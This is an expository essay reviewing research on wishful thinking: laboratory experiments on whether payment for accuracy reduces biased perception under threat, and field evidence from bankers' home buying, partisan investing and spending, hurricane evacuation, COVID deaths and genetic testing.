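Offering money for accuracy does little after people have lost access to the evidence. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks in which people could not take a second look with one in which they could. The tasks used tilted stripes and coloured dots, which have nothing to do with politics or self-image. Across five experiments with 1,714 participants, people were worse at recognising patterns that could bring them an electric shock or lose them money. Larger payments for accuracy reduced this bias only among some of those who could take a second look.

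### Failing to see a threat

In the shock experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted slightly to the left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt was dangerous. If it was the left, a patch that tilted left was followed by a shock one time in three, within about eight seconds, and a patch that tilted right was never followed by one. The researchers adjusted the current for each person until that person repeatedly rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10.

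The answer had no effect on the shock, so people earned the most by reporting the tilt as accurately as possible. But a woman who thought she had seen a left tilt, and wasn't sure, could wait more calmly if she came to believe the pattern had tilted right. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the percentage of safe patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous ones. Each tilt was dangerous in some trials and safe in others, so a general habit of answering "left" could not produce a gap. People correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

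Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Participants started with a sum and could lose part of it whenever a dangerous pattern appeared.

| What people judged | What they could suffer | Participants | Gap in accuracy | Smaller and larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4 points | €1 and €20 |
| Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 17 points | £0.10 and £8 |
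| Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4 points | £0.05 and £10 |
| Majority colour of 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8 points | £0.05 and £10 |

Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones, where guessing would give 50%. It isn't clear why the gap varied so much between experiments. The researchers suggest that it may have been small in the shock experiment because the invitation mentioned shocks, which could have put off the people who feared them most.

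In all four experiments, the gap was wider when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest ones. This fits Kunda's view that people need some ambiguity in the evidence to reach the conclusion they want.

### Did people believe their answers?

A participant might have recognized the dangerous pattern but reported the safe one, perhaps from a superstitious feeling that her answer could ward off the loss. In the three online experiments, Engelmann and colleagues asked participants afterwards what had determined the losses. The gap was 8.3 points among the 81% who knew that their answers had played no part and 9.7 points among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

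Another possibility is that people named the safe pattern only when they had no idea, like voters who don't know the unemployment rate and guess in their party's favour. The shock experiment can test this because people also stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, and their bonus depended on it. Someone who had no idea and guessed "safe" should have stated 50%, which counts as the same belief whichever pattern appeared. The gap should therefore have vanished once the researchers took confidence into account, but it remained about as large. Participants could still have overstated their confidence slightly, because small exaggerations reduced their expected bonus as little as they do under the quadratic scoring rule.

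The threat of a loss mostly shifted people's answers towards safety and did little to reduce their overall accuracy. If fear had also made people worse at the task, they should have been clearly more accurate in trials where no loss was possible than in the threatening trials as a whole, counting safe and dangerous patterns together. Accuracy in the two kinds of trial was almost identical in the dot experiment and differed by 2.7 points in the single-patch loss experiment.

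### When a larger bonus helped

The bonus for a correct answer changed between blocks of trials, so each person was offered both the smaller and the larger amount. In the single-patch loss experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of ten pence and 17.0 points with £8. In the shock experiment, the gap was 1.4 points narrower with the larger bonus, which could be chance. The larger bonus did not narrow the gap in the eight-patch experiment.

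Some of these results are more informative than others. The shock experiment had only 60 participants, too few to rule out that €20 removed the whole gap. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, the larger bonus is unlikely to have cut the gap by more than about a quarter in the single-patch loss experiment, or by more than about two fifths in the eight-patch experiment.

People did notice the money in the single-patch loss experiment. When the bonus was larger, they took about 4% longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder. But the patch had already disappeared, so they couldn't look at it again, and their accuracy hardly changed.

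The dots were different because people could look at them for up to 40 seconds, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer. The majority colour had between 51 and 54 of the 100 dots. The larger bonus made people take about 17% longer and raised their accuracy by 1.6 points, but the gap did not clearly shrink for the group as a whole. Engelmann and colleagues then grouped people by how often they said they had counted. The 53% who never counted were as biased with the larger bonus as with the smaller one. Among the 38% who sometimes counted, the larger bonus narrowed the gap. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias with either bonus.

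The evidence that a larger bonus can help therefore comes from one subgroup in one experiment, the 154 people who sometimes counted. The reduction in their gap is statistically significant, but the result for all counters together falls just short. People also chose whether to count, so those who did may differ from the rest in other ways. The explanation is plausible mainly because it fits the stronger finding that wishful thinking fell when the researchers made the patterns clearer, since counting also makes the answer clearer.

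### What this means for the models

Engelmann and colleagues had expected larger bonuses to reduce the bias. They started from a model like Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against its costs, and added a mental cost of departing from what one has seen. It predicts that

gap = 2 × σ × *q* × *Z* / (*M* + 2λ)

*Z* is how bad the shock or loss would be, and *q* is the chance of suffering it after a dangerous pattern. σ (sigma) measures how much a person minds the wait. *M* is the bonus, and λ (lambda) is the mental effort of distorting the belief, which is greater when the pattern is clear. The formula has the same form as the one for the job applicant's overstatement, with the wish in the numerator and two restraints in the denominator.

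A larger *M* should narrow the gap, though a defender of the formula could reply that λ is so large that a few pounds make no visible difference. The result for *Z* is harder to explain away, because the gap should grow in proportion to *Z* whatever the value of λ. When the possible loss rose from ten pence to £5, the gap grew by about 2.7 points, which could be chance. Dread surely did not grow fifty-fold with the money, since the average anxiety rating rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but the formula still implies a noticeable increase in the gap.

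Mayraz's model correctly predicts that the bonus has no direct effect and that better information reduces the bias. It also implies that a larger stake in the outcome increases bias, so it has the same difficulty with the £5 loss. Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can shift their beliefs freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but no further. In that case, neither the bonus nor the size of the threat would matter directly. A bonus would help only if it led people to get better evidence, which they can do without suspecting that they are biased.

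### Losses and gains

Most earlier laboratory studies had offered people a possible gain, and their results were mixed. In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether wishful thinking depended on the prospect of a loss. They gave 300 people £16 and took away 50 pence whenever a loss pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8.

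People in the loss group were about 14 points better at identifying the patterns that cost them nothing. People in the gain group were about 5 points worse at identifying the patterns that paid them, which looks like pessimism. The loss group reported more anxiety and the gain group more excitement. The researchers conclude that negative emotions such as anxiety are an important cause of wishful thinking.

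The pessimism may not reflect what people believed. A cautious person might say "no gain" as insurance, since she then has a chance of the accuracy bonus when she receives nothing else. The pessimism was weaker among people who described themselves as risk-takers, which fits this explanation. But the accuracy bonus was £1 for one randomly chosen trial out of 32, so a correct answer was worth about three pence on average. That is very little insurance against missing out on 50 pence, although people may not have worked this out.

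### Forecasting prices

Mayraz tested his model with an experiment that also concerned gains. Subjects looked at a chart of a financial asset's past prices and predicted its price at a later point. They earned a bonus for accuracy and a separate award that rose with the price for some subjects and fell with it for others. Subjects who gained from high prices made higher predictions than those who gained from low prices. The difference was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty, and it did not depend on how much Mayraz paid for accuracy.

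In this design, hedging would make wishful thinking look smaller, because a cautious subject who gains from a high price should predict a somewhat lower price than she expects. Subjects instead tended to predict prices that favored them, so their real expectations may have been even further apart than their answers.

However, the result may not be reliable. Engelmann and colleagues report that an unpublished 2022 study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez did not reproduce it and instead found apparent pessimism, as in the gain group. Hedging could also explain that pessimism. Mayraz found that a larger bonus made no difference, but this is evidence about payment only if there was a bias to reduce, and it is uncertain whether there was one for gains.

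### Predictions and probabilities

How researchers ask the question also affects how much wishful thinking they find. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which found that people tend to predict the outcome they want. It found no such bias when people stated a probability or their confidence. Someone who thinks two outcomes are equally likely can predict the one she slightly prefers and still put its probability at 50%.

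*Is Optimism Real?* (Simmons and Massey, 2012) tested whether optimism persists even when the prize for accuracy is large, by offering football fans small or large prizes for accurate predictions. According to Engelmann and colleagues, prizes of up to $50 did not correct the fans' excessive optimism about their own team.

Varying the size of the prize helps show whether fans believe their optimistic predictions or make them out of loyalty. Suppose a fan privately gives his team a 40% chance and can win a prize for naming the winner. Naming his own team lowers his chance of the prize from 60% to 40%. With a $5 prize, that costs him a dollar on average, which he might be happy to pay to avoid betting against his side. With a $50 prize, it costs him ten dollars. If fans are just as optimistic when the prize is larger, most of them probably believe what they say. The argument doesn't apply to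 a fan who considers the match even, since naming his own team costs him nothing, whatever the prize.

Most other studies have also found that payment has little effect on optimism. Engelmann and colleagues cite two of them. Lench and Ditto found that incentives did not change people's optimism about bad events in their own lives, and Coutts found that larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking. Armor and Sackett offer some evidence to the contrary, because people in their study were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, although real and hypothetical events differ in more than the consequences of being wrong.

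### When two explanations fit the evidence

Much of the evidence in ordinary life supports different conclusions depending on how one explains it. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studied how wishes affect beliefs when the evidence has two possible explanations. He showed 193 students at Purdue University two carts, A and B, each carrying an urn X and an urn Y. The four urns held different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer chose a cart and an urn at random, drew a ball and showed its colour. The students then stated the probability that the ball came from an X urn.

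In half of the tasks, X and Y paid the same. In the other half, students received about 13 cents more if the computer had chosen X, so they had a reason to hope for X. In every task, an accurate answer improved their chance of winning about 53 cents under the binarized scoring rule. Qiao showed students the details of the rule only if they asked, as Danz and colleagues advise.

In one task, X and Y are equally likely and the ball is purple. If the ball came from cart A, the chance that it came from an X is 74%. If it came from cart B, the chance is only 29%. Cart B is more likely to yield a purple ball (60%, compared with 47.5% for cart A). Taking both carts into account, Bayes' rule gives a 49% chance that the ball came from an X. A student who considers only the cart that best fits the evidence says 29%.

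Qiao assumes that wishing leads people to give more weight to evidence for the urn they prefer, much as in Mayraz's model. The table shows how this would affect the two kinds of student in his example.

| How much more X counts than Y | Student who weighs both carts | Student who settles on one cart |
|---|---|---|
| No more | 49% | 29% |
| 1.6 times as much | 60% | 40% |
| 1.8 times as much | 63% | 83% |

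In the bottom row, the wish is now just strong enough to make cart A look like the better explanation. The student who relies on one cart switches to cart A, and her answer jumps. She may sincerely feel that she is following the evidence.

Qiao classified the students by their answers in the tasks where both urns paid the same: 132 weighed both carts, 33 settled on one and 28 mostly ignored the ball. When X paid more, the stated probability of X rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. It rose by 8.4 points among students who settled on one cart and by 0.5 points, not distinguishable from zero, among those who weighed both. Hedging is unlikely to explain the increase, because a student who was hedging would have understated the probability of X.

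The larger effect may be partly a statistical artefact. In most of the tasks, settling on one cart implies a low probability for X. Some students may have ended up in that group partly because they happened to give low answers, and their answers in the other tasks would then tend to be higher even if they had no wish. Qiao used 27 answers from each student, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. He also expected a larger effect in tasks where a weaker wish should be enough to cause a switch, but found no clear difference. Because he asked only for probabilities, he couldn't observe which cart a student had in mind.

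Qiao did not vary the payment for accuracy, so his experiment doesn't show whether more money would have helped. It does suggest how some wishful thinking could persist despite payment. A person who accepts the explanation that seems to fit best already believes she is doing what the payment rewards.

### Were the payments too small?

Participants could win £8 or €20 for recognising a pattern, but they were not paid this for every correct answer. In the single-patch loss experiment, the researchers randomly chose one of up to 48 trials with the larger bonus and paid £8 if the answer was right. Each correct answer was therefore worth about 17 pence on average. A participant who was 60% sure she had seen the dangerous pattern but called it safe gave up about three pence in expected winnings.

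Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking cost each person up to 87 pence, or about ten minutes' pay on the recruitment website. They compared people's accuracy on dangerous patterns (60.3%) with their accuracy when no loss was possible (71.2%). But the same bias made people more accurate on safe patterns, so their accuracy over safe and dangerous patterns together was only 2.7 points lower than when no loss was possible. At £8 for one randomly chosen trial, that difference comes to about 22 pence. So even with the bonus raised eighty-fold, most people stood to lose little money through wishful thinking.

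Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, paid far more. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further, and gave them questions that people often get wrong. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two more for a possible bonus. The researchers chose one of the second pair at random to count for payment. A correct answer to that question earned some students the equivalent of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. Because each question in the pair had a 50% chance of counting, a correct answer was worth $65 on average to students in the higher-paid group.

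The questions in one set have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In another set, people estimate probabilities. For example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 8%, but most people put it much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third set, people decide which cards they must turn over to check whether a rule holds.

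| Type of question | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Probabilities, stated as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Probabilities, stated as numbers of people | 25% | about 33% |
| Checking a rule about numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Checking a rule about drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Students with the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions, but only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant. The larger bonus also did not stop students from basing their estimates on an irrelevant number they had just seen. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, most of them experimental economists, to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

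The students apparently believed the offer, since they worked longer for it and two thirds of them later remembered the exact amount. But they had no way to turn the extra time into better answers. Across all the data, an extra minute on a question went with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The bat question is an exception because it is easy to check. If the ball costs 10 shillings and the bat costs 100 more, together they cost 120.

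These are errors of reasoning rather than desire, since nobody wants the ball to cost 10 shillings. The experiment therefore can't show whether a month's income would overcome a wish. Payment might help a wishful person even less than it helped the Nairobi students, because her wish is an additional obstacle. But she may also have a good method that she isn't using, like the people who could have counted the dots, and then a large payment might help her more. The experiment does rule out the general claim that people get things right once enough money is at stake.

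The finding agrees with earlier research. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed experiments on financial incentives in 1999 and concluded, in a sentence that Enke and colleagues quote, that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives." The evidence they had mostly compared small payments with none, or with slightly larger ones. Enke and colleagues extend the conclusion to sums that are large relative to a student's monthly budget. Engelmann and colleagues added the dots because, as they note from the same review, extra effort improves performance in some tasks but not in others.

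No one seems to have combined the two designs by offering a month's income to people who strongly want a particular answer to be true and can check it. So the finding that larger bonuses did not help in the wishful-thinking experiments is good evidence about bonuses of a few pence per answer, but weaker evidence about large ones.

### Does fear make people more realistic?

The shock and loss experiments suggest that fear encourages wishful thinking. In 2018, Neil Garrett and colleagues reported almost the reverse. In their task, people estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes, learn how common each is, and estimate again. Earlier studies had found that people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Garrett and colleagues reported that this optimistic pattern disappeared in the laboratory when people felt under threat, and they found supporting evidence among firefighters.

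Critics have questioned whether the task measures optimism at all. As Engelmann and colleagues note, Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) argue that people who update their beliefs correctly could produce the same results. For example, suppose a careful driver puts her risk of a serious accident at 20% and the average risk at 30%. She then learns that the average is really 25%. This is good news, and if she still considers herself a third safer than average, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. But a researcher who compares the 25% with her own 20% will classify the news as bad and conclude that she ignored it.

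Such cases need not cancel out, because for many misfortunes a few people at very high risk raise the average, so most people are below it. Burton and colleagues also found the uneven pattern for events that are neither good nor bad, where there is nothing to be optimistic about. Garrett and Tali Sharot defended the task against Shah and colleagues in 2017, reporting that the bias held up in three further tests.

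The criticism doesn't fully explain the effect of threat. If the method makes people look optimistic when they aren't, it should do so for calm and frightened people alike, unless fear also changes their first estimates. A difference between the two groups therefore suggests that fear had some effect, but it is less clear that it reduced optimism.

The two sets of results may be compatible because the fear had different sources. In the shock experiment, people feared the thing they had to judge, and believing that the pattern was safe gave them immediate relief. In the laboratory study by Garrett and colleagues, the threat was separate from the misfortunes in the questions, so a more optimistic estimate of one's chance of an accident would not have removed it. Fear could make people more alert to bad news in general and still make them reluctant to recognise the particular danger they face.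 The patches in the shock experiment were also hard to see, while the accident rate in the Garrett study was a plain number on a screen, which left less room for a comforting interpretation.

Engelmann and colleagues found further signs that anxiety goes with more wishful thinking. In the two experiments where they asked, people who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was weak. In the shock experiment, the gap was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, perhaps because people got used to the shocks, but with 60 participants the difference could also be chance.

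## Are people more realistic when their own money or health is at stake?

In laboratory experiments, wishful thinking rarely cost people more than a few pence. In real life, people can lose their savings or their lives by acting on a false belief, and researchers can observe what they do as well as what they say. But as with the bets on Trump's return to office, taking such risks can show that people sincerely hold a belief without showing how they came to hold it.

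Suppose a man stays at home while a hurricane approaches. His belief may be motivated, if he has persuaded himself that the storm will miss because he can't bear the thought of losing the house. Or he may have different information from his neighbours, or trust different people. If a radio host he likes says forecasters always exaggerate, he may be reasoning sensibly from what he has heard. He may also see the same danger as his neighbours but have different preferences, because he won't leave his dogs behind. Counting who stayed doesn't separate these explanations, so researchers need a comparison whose result depends on which one is right.

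### Bankers and their own homes

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors (securitisation). House prices across 20 metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the bankers had seen the crash coming and carried on anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes. A banker's bonus might lead her to sell securities she thinks are worthless, but it gives her no reason to buy an overpriced house for herself.

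Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference and used public records to trace the homes they had owned. They also traced the homes of 400 analysts who covered company shares outside housebuilding, and of 400 lawyers outside property law, whom they matched to the managers by age and place of work. The first two rows of the table show averages of each group's yearly figures for the boom. The last two come from a calculation in which each person starts with the homes they owned in 2000 and enough cash to pay for everything they bought later.

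| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes bought and moves to more expensive homes, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Return if they had kept their original homes and never traded | 36.6% | 36.9% | 37.7% |

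The managers sold no more than the others before the crash and bought more, whereas people who foresaw it should have sold or at least held off buying. The difference in buying was clearest in 2005, when the managers made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7.0. All three groups lost money by trading, compared with staying put, but after adjustment for age, trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. The difference in losses between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

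The main alternative explanation is that the managers were getting richer. Among those who bought homes, the average income on mortgage records rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% among analysts. But a manager who expected the housing market to collapse should have expected her bonuses to fall too, and so should have bought a home that was modest for her current income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers did this. The average manager's purchase cost 3.2 times her income before the boom and 3.4 times during it. Managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

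Income may still explain part of the result. In 2002, before the years that Cheng and colleagues treat as the bubble, the managers bought more than the analysts by almost as wide a margin as in 2005. That looks like the effect of having more money or a greater liking for property, neither of which requires a mistaken forecast.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether managers who feared a crash could have bought houses and left the risk with someone else. The typical buyer in every group borrowed about 80% of the price, and managers did not favour states where lenders can't pursue a defaulting owner's other assets. Public records don't show whether any managers had bet against housing in the stock market, although such bets are expensive and track house prices poorly.

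All this is strong evidence against the idea that the managers knew and kept quiet, but weaker evidence that they believed what they wanted to believe. The most suggestive comparison is within the securitisation group, between 161 people at firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 at firms that invested in them. Trading cost the issuers 7.2 percentage points compared with keeping their original homes, and the investors only 1.6. People who sold mortgage securities had an obvious reason to want house prices to keep rising. But they also worked among colleagues who expected prices to rise, and optimists may have been more likely to take the job.

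Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't tell why the managers were unaware of the bubble. They also leave open the possibility that nobody could have recognised it from the information available. In *What the Bankers Knew*, from the Tuck School of Business, Cheng suggests that the hype may have blinded the managers to warning signs. Whatever the reason, the managers did no better than the lawyers, even though they had a large stake in the decision and it concerned the subject they knew best.

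### Investors after the 2016 election

After Donald Trump won the election in November 2016, Republicans told pollsters they had become more optimistic about the economy, and Democrats said they had become more pessimistic. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues (2022) used data on the portfolios of millions of American households to examine whether people's investments moved in the same directions. Likely Republicans put a larger share of their money into stocks and chose investments that rise and fall more sharply with the market, while likely Democrats moved money into safe assets.

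The word "likely" is needed because the researchers inferred people's politics from their zip codes, as an earlier version of *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2020) explains. This makes the parties look more alike than they are. If 70% of investors in one area are Republicans and 30% in another, the difference between the two areas is only 40% of the difference between a Republican and a Democrat.

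A lasting difference in appetite for risk can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions after a single event. But the election could have changed people's circumstances. A Democrat who worked in renewable energy might have moved her savings somewhere safe because she feared for her job, even if she expected the stock market to do well. Meeuwis and colleagues used detailed controls for this kind of hedging, for local economic conditions and for preferences, and conclude that differing beliefs caused the split. In their account, investors interpreted the same public information using different models of how the world works.

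So the optimism that Republicans reported was sincere, at least among those who traded on it, but it may not have been motivated. A Republican who had believed for twenty years that tax cuts raise profits had a reason to buy stocks in November 2016, and would have had the same reason if she disliked Trump. Portfolio data can't show whether her optimism came from that belief or from her pleasure at the result. Having their own money at stake did not make Republicans and Democrats agree, much as identical investors bet against each other in Brunnermeier and Parker's market.

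A small share of investors accounts for the result. Most people either did not change their expectations much or did not act on them.

### Does partisan optimism change what people buy?

People who expect a stronger economy should spend more, because they expect to earn more. Gerber and Huber (2009), in *Partisanship and Economic Behavior*, tested this using county records of taxable sales after presidential elections. They found that spending changed with a county's politics, which suggested that partisans believed what they told pollsters about the economy.

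The finding has not held up well. A later reanalysis shows that the relationship disappears without the 1996 data from Texas. Texas has 254 counties, many more than any other state, so an unusual year there can strongly affect a comparison of counties. The same researcher also did not find the relationship in two more presidential elections.

Gerber and Huber also surveyed 2,000 voters in October 2006 and again in November, just after Democrats had won control of Congress. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pocketbook politics*, Democrats raised the amount they planned to spend on vacations by an average of $286, from about $1,400, and Republicans cut theirs. The economy had hardly changed between the surveys. But respondents could report a plan without spending the money, and a Democrat can express delight at the election result through a vacation budget as easily as through an opinion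 about unemployment.

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, compared spending plans with actual purchases. One question in the monthly survey they used asks how well the government is handling inflation and unemployment. When the presidency changed parties in 2000 and 2008, this rating fell by 1.4 standard deviations in a county that voted entirely for the loser, relative to one that voted entirely for the winner. The rating did not shift significantly in 2004 or 2012, when the sitting president won. Incomes, taxes and government benefits grew at similar rates in Republican and Democratic areas, so the change in opinion did not reflect a change in local economic conditions.

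After the 2008 election, people's stated plans to buy a car shifted with their politics, but car sales and credit card spending did not shift detectably.

Mian and colleagues describe their estimates as precise. For a one-standard-deviation rise in people's opinion of government policy, they can rule out an increase of more than 7 percentage points in the growth of car sales, or more than 3.4 points in the growth of card spending. But the election moved opinion by 1.4 standard deviations, so growth in a county made up entirely of the winner's supporters could still have exceeded growth in one made up entirely of the loser's supporters by nearly 10 points for car sales and nearly 5 for card spending. The possible differences are smaller between real counties, which are mixed, but still large enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

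The 2016 election provided a stronger test because opinion moved much further. Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending* reports that the relative jump in optimism was eight to nine times as large as in 2000 and three to four times as large as after Barack Obama's victories. Republicans told the polling company Gallup that their spending had risen by 6%, but by June 2017 car buying had not increased in the counties that voted heavily for Trump. The published version of this work, *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023), also finds that expectations shifted after the 2008 and 2016 elections but actual spending did not.

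Other economists disagree. In *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, Kamdar and Ray (2023) also combine survey and spending data, and argue that party affiliation plays a central role in both expectations and spending. They find that people's general outlook on the economy is very stable except when the White House changes hands, when optimists become pessimists and vice versa. A 2026 conference poster, *The Political Economy of Home Buying*, reports that politically aligned buyers tend to buy homes earlier and earn lower returns. If that holds up, acting on their optimism cost those buyers money, though they may also have bought early because they felt more secure in their jobs.

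The evidence on everyday spending favours Mian and colleagues. In the portfolio results, however, some people did move their savings. This makes it hard to explain the survey answers entirely as cheering that stopped when people went to buy something, though that is the most natural reading of the spending evidence.

### The country's prospects and one's own

A voter can sincerely believe that the economy is about to boom and still have no reason to buy a car, if she doesn't expect the boom to reach her. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, looked for this gap between national and personal expectations across the 12 US presidential elections from 1980 to 2024. They paired questions about the country with questions about the respondent, such as the unemployment rate with the chance of losing one's own job. When the presidency changed parties, expectations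 about the country reversed sharply along party lines. Expectations about personal finances and job security moved much less, or hardly at all.

Koh and colleagues argue that this is why elections have so little effect on household spending, which depends mainly on what people expect to earn themselves. The same distinction could reconcile the spending results with the portfolio results. The value of a stock market fund depends on the national economy, so an investor with strong views about the economy has a reason to trade even if she expects her own earnings to stay the same.

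Most respondents to these surveys never gave their party, so Koh and colleagues predicted it from age, education, income, region and similar characteristics. Only 56.7% of the predictions they could check were right. If everyone belonged to one of two parties and mistakes were equally common in both, this error rate would shrink any measured difference between the parties to about 13% of its true size. The reversal in national expectations must be large to still show up, but a smaller partisan shift in personal expectations could easily have been missed. Koh and colleagues include these errors in their statistical model, which helps, but the contrast between national and personal expectations is better supported than the claim that personal expectations don't move.

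Caplan's theory of rational irrationality would predict this contrast, but the contrast may not show that personal stakes make people more realistic. People know far more about their own pay than about the unemployment rate, so they might be more accurate about their pay even if they had nothing to gain from accuracy.

The lack of a partisan gap doesn't show that people are accurate. Republicans want the economy to do well under a Republican president more than Democrats do, so wishful thinking can make their forecasts differ. But everyone wants their own income to rise, whoever is president. If Republicans and Democrats both overestimated their future pay by a tenth, comparing the two parties wouldn't reveal the error. The securitisation managers seem to have made this sort of mistake about their bonuses.

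Koh and colleagues also question how much partisanship explains disagreement about the economy. In their model, it accounts for no more than 10% of the differences between people's national forecasts, and differences in personal circumstances account for more. People who expect new government policies to benefit them personally also expect the whole economy to do better. Partisans may therefore be generalising from their own circumstances, which is poor reasoning but can happen without any wish to flatter their party. If so, it is a little puzzling that personal expectations move so little after elections, unless most people expect only small benefits from their own side's policies.

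### Leaving before the hurricane

Deciding whether to evacuate directly affects a person's own safety. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, some conservative commentators dismissed the official warnings. *Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to see who left, and inferred how people had voted from the 2016 results in their precincts. In Florida, 45% of likely Clinton voters evacuated before Irma, compared with 34% of likely Trump voters.

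The gap remained when the researchers compared people who lived within 150 metres of each other, so it probably wasn't just because Trump voters lived in safer places, such as further inland. There was also no such gap in earlier hurricanes, so a stable difference between the groups, such as Trump voters disliking being told to leave or having more property to protect, is a poor explanation for what happened in 2017.

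Wishful thinking alone doesn't explain it either, since nearly everyone in Florida wanted Irma to miss, including the Clinton voters who left. But people on one side had begun hearing from commentators they trusted that the warnings were overblown. So this was mostly a case of different information and trust. Motivation could have played a part earlier, if people preferred those commentators for sharing their politics or for offering a reason to stay at home. Peterson and Iyengar's participants chose their news along party lines even when paid for accuracy.

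The evacuation figures don't show which side misjudged the danger. Leaving means hours on crowded roads and the cost of somewhere to stay, and most people who sit out a hurricane survive, so someone with an accurate view of the risk might reasonably stay or leave. The study does show that neighbours who faced the same storm acted on different views of it, even with their lives under threat.

### Deaths before and after the vaccines

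Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) studied deaths during COVID-19 in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linking voter registrations in Florida and Ohio to 538,159 deaths between 2018 and 2021. They estimated how many of each party's voters would have died in normal times, allowing for age, and calculated how far actual deaths exceeded that number.

Every adult could get a vaccine by May 2021. Before then, the excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterward, it was 7.7 points higher among Republicans. Wallace and colleagues put the later Republican rate at 43% above the Democratic one, so deaths must have been roughly 18% above normal among Democrats and 26% among Republicans.

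The earlier period provides a baseline, as the earlier hurricanes did. If the gap existed because Republicans were in worse health or lived further from good hospitals, it should have appeared from the start. The gap was also wider in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, so they couldn't show directly that refusing the vaccine caused the extra deaths, and the gap was mainly in Ohio. Other habits may have diverged at the same time. If people who refused the vaccine also stopped avoiding crowds, for example, that could explain some of the deaths.

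All three explanations remain possible here. Some people may have refused the vaccine because they hoped the virus was harmless, others because they distrusted the officials and drug companies who said the vaccine was safe, and others because they objected to the pressure, even though they accepted the official figures. The similar death rates in the first year are weak evidence against general Republican indifference to the disease, although the virus was harder for anyone to avoid before there was a vaccine. Paying people for accuracy did little to narrow the partisan gap in survey answers about COVID-19, which suggests that much of the disagreement was sincere.

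The danger was large for the country, but the decision stake was small for many individuals, which may be why a risk of death did so little to correct the error, if it was one. Suppose refusing a vaccine adds one in 5,000 to a healthy person's chance of dying. If a million such people refuse, about 200 more of them will die, which is easy to see in the records. The rest lose nothing they can notice. As with Caplan's voter, a comforting mistake does each person who refuses little harm on average. The argument is much weaker for the old, who had far more to lose by misjudging the risk.

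### Not wanting to know

In the cases so far, the evidence was in dispute. With some illnesses, people can get an undisputed answer, but some choose not to. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they did, years before any symptoms appear.

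Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease. Few took the test for it before they had symptoms, even though the test is accurate and costs little. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health. They made major decisions, such as when to retire, much as people without the disease do, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

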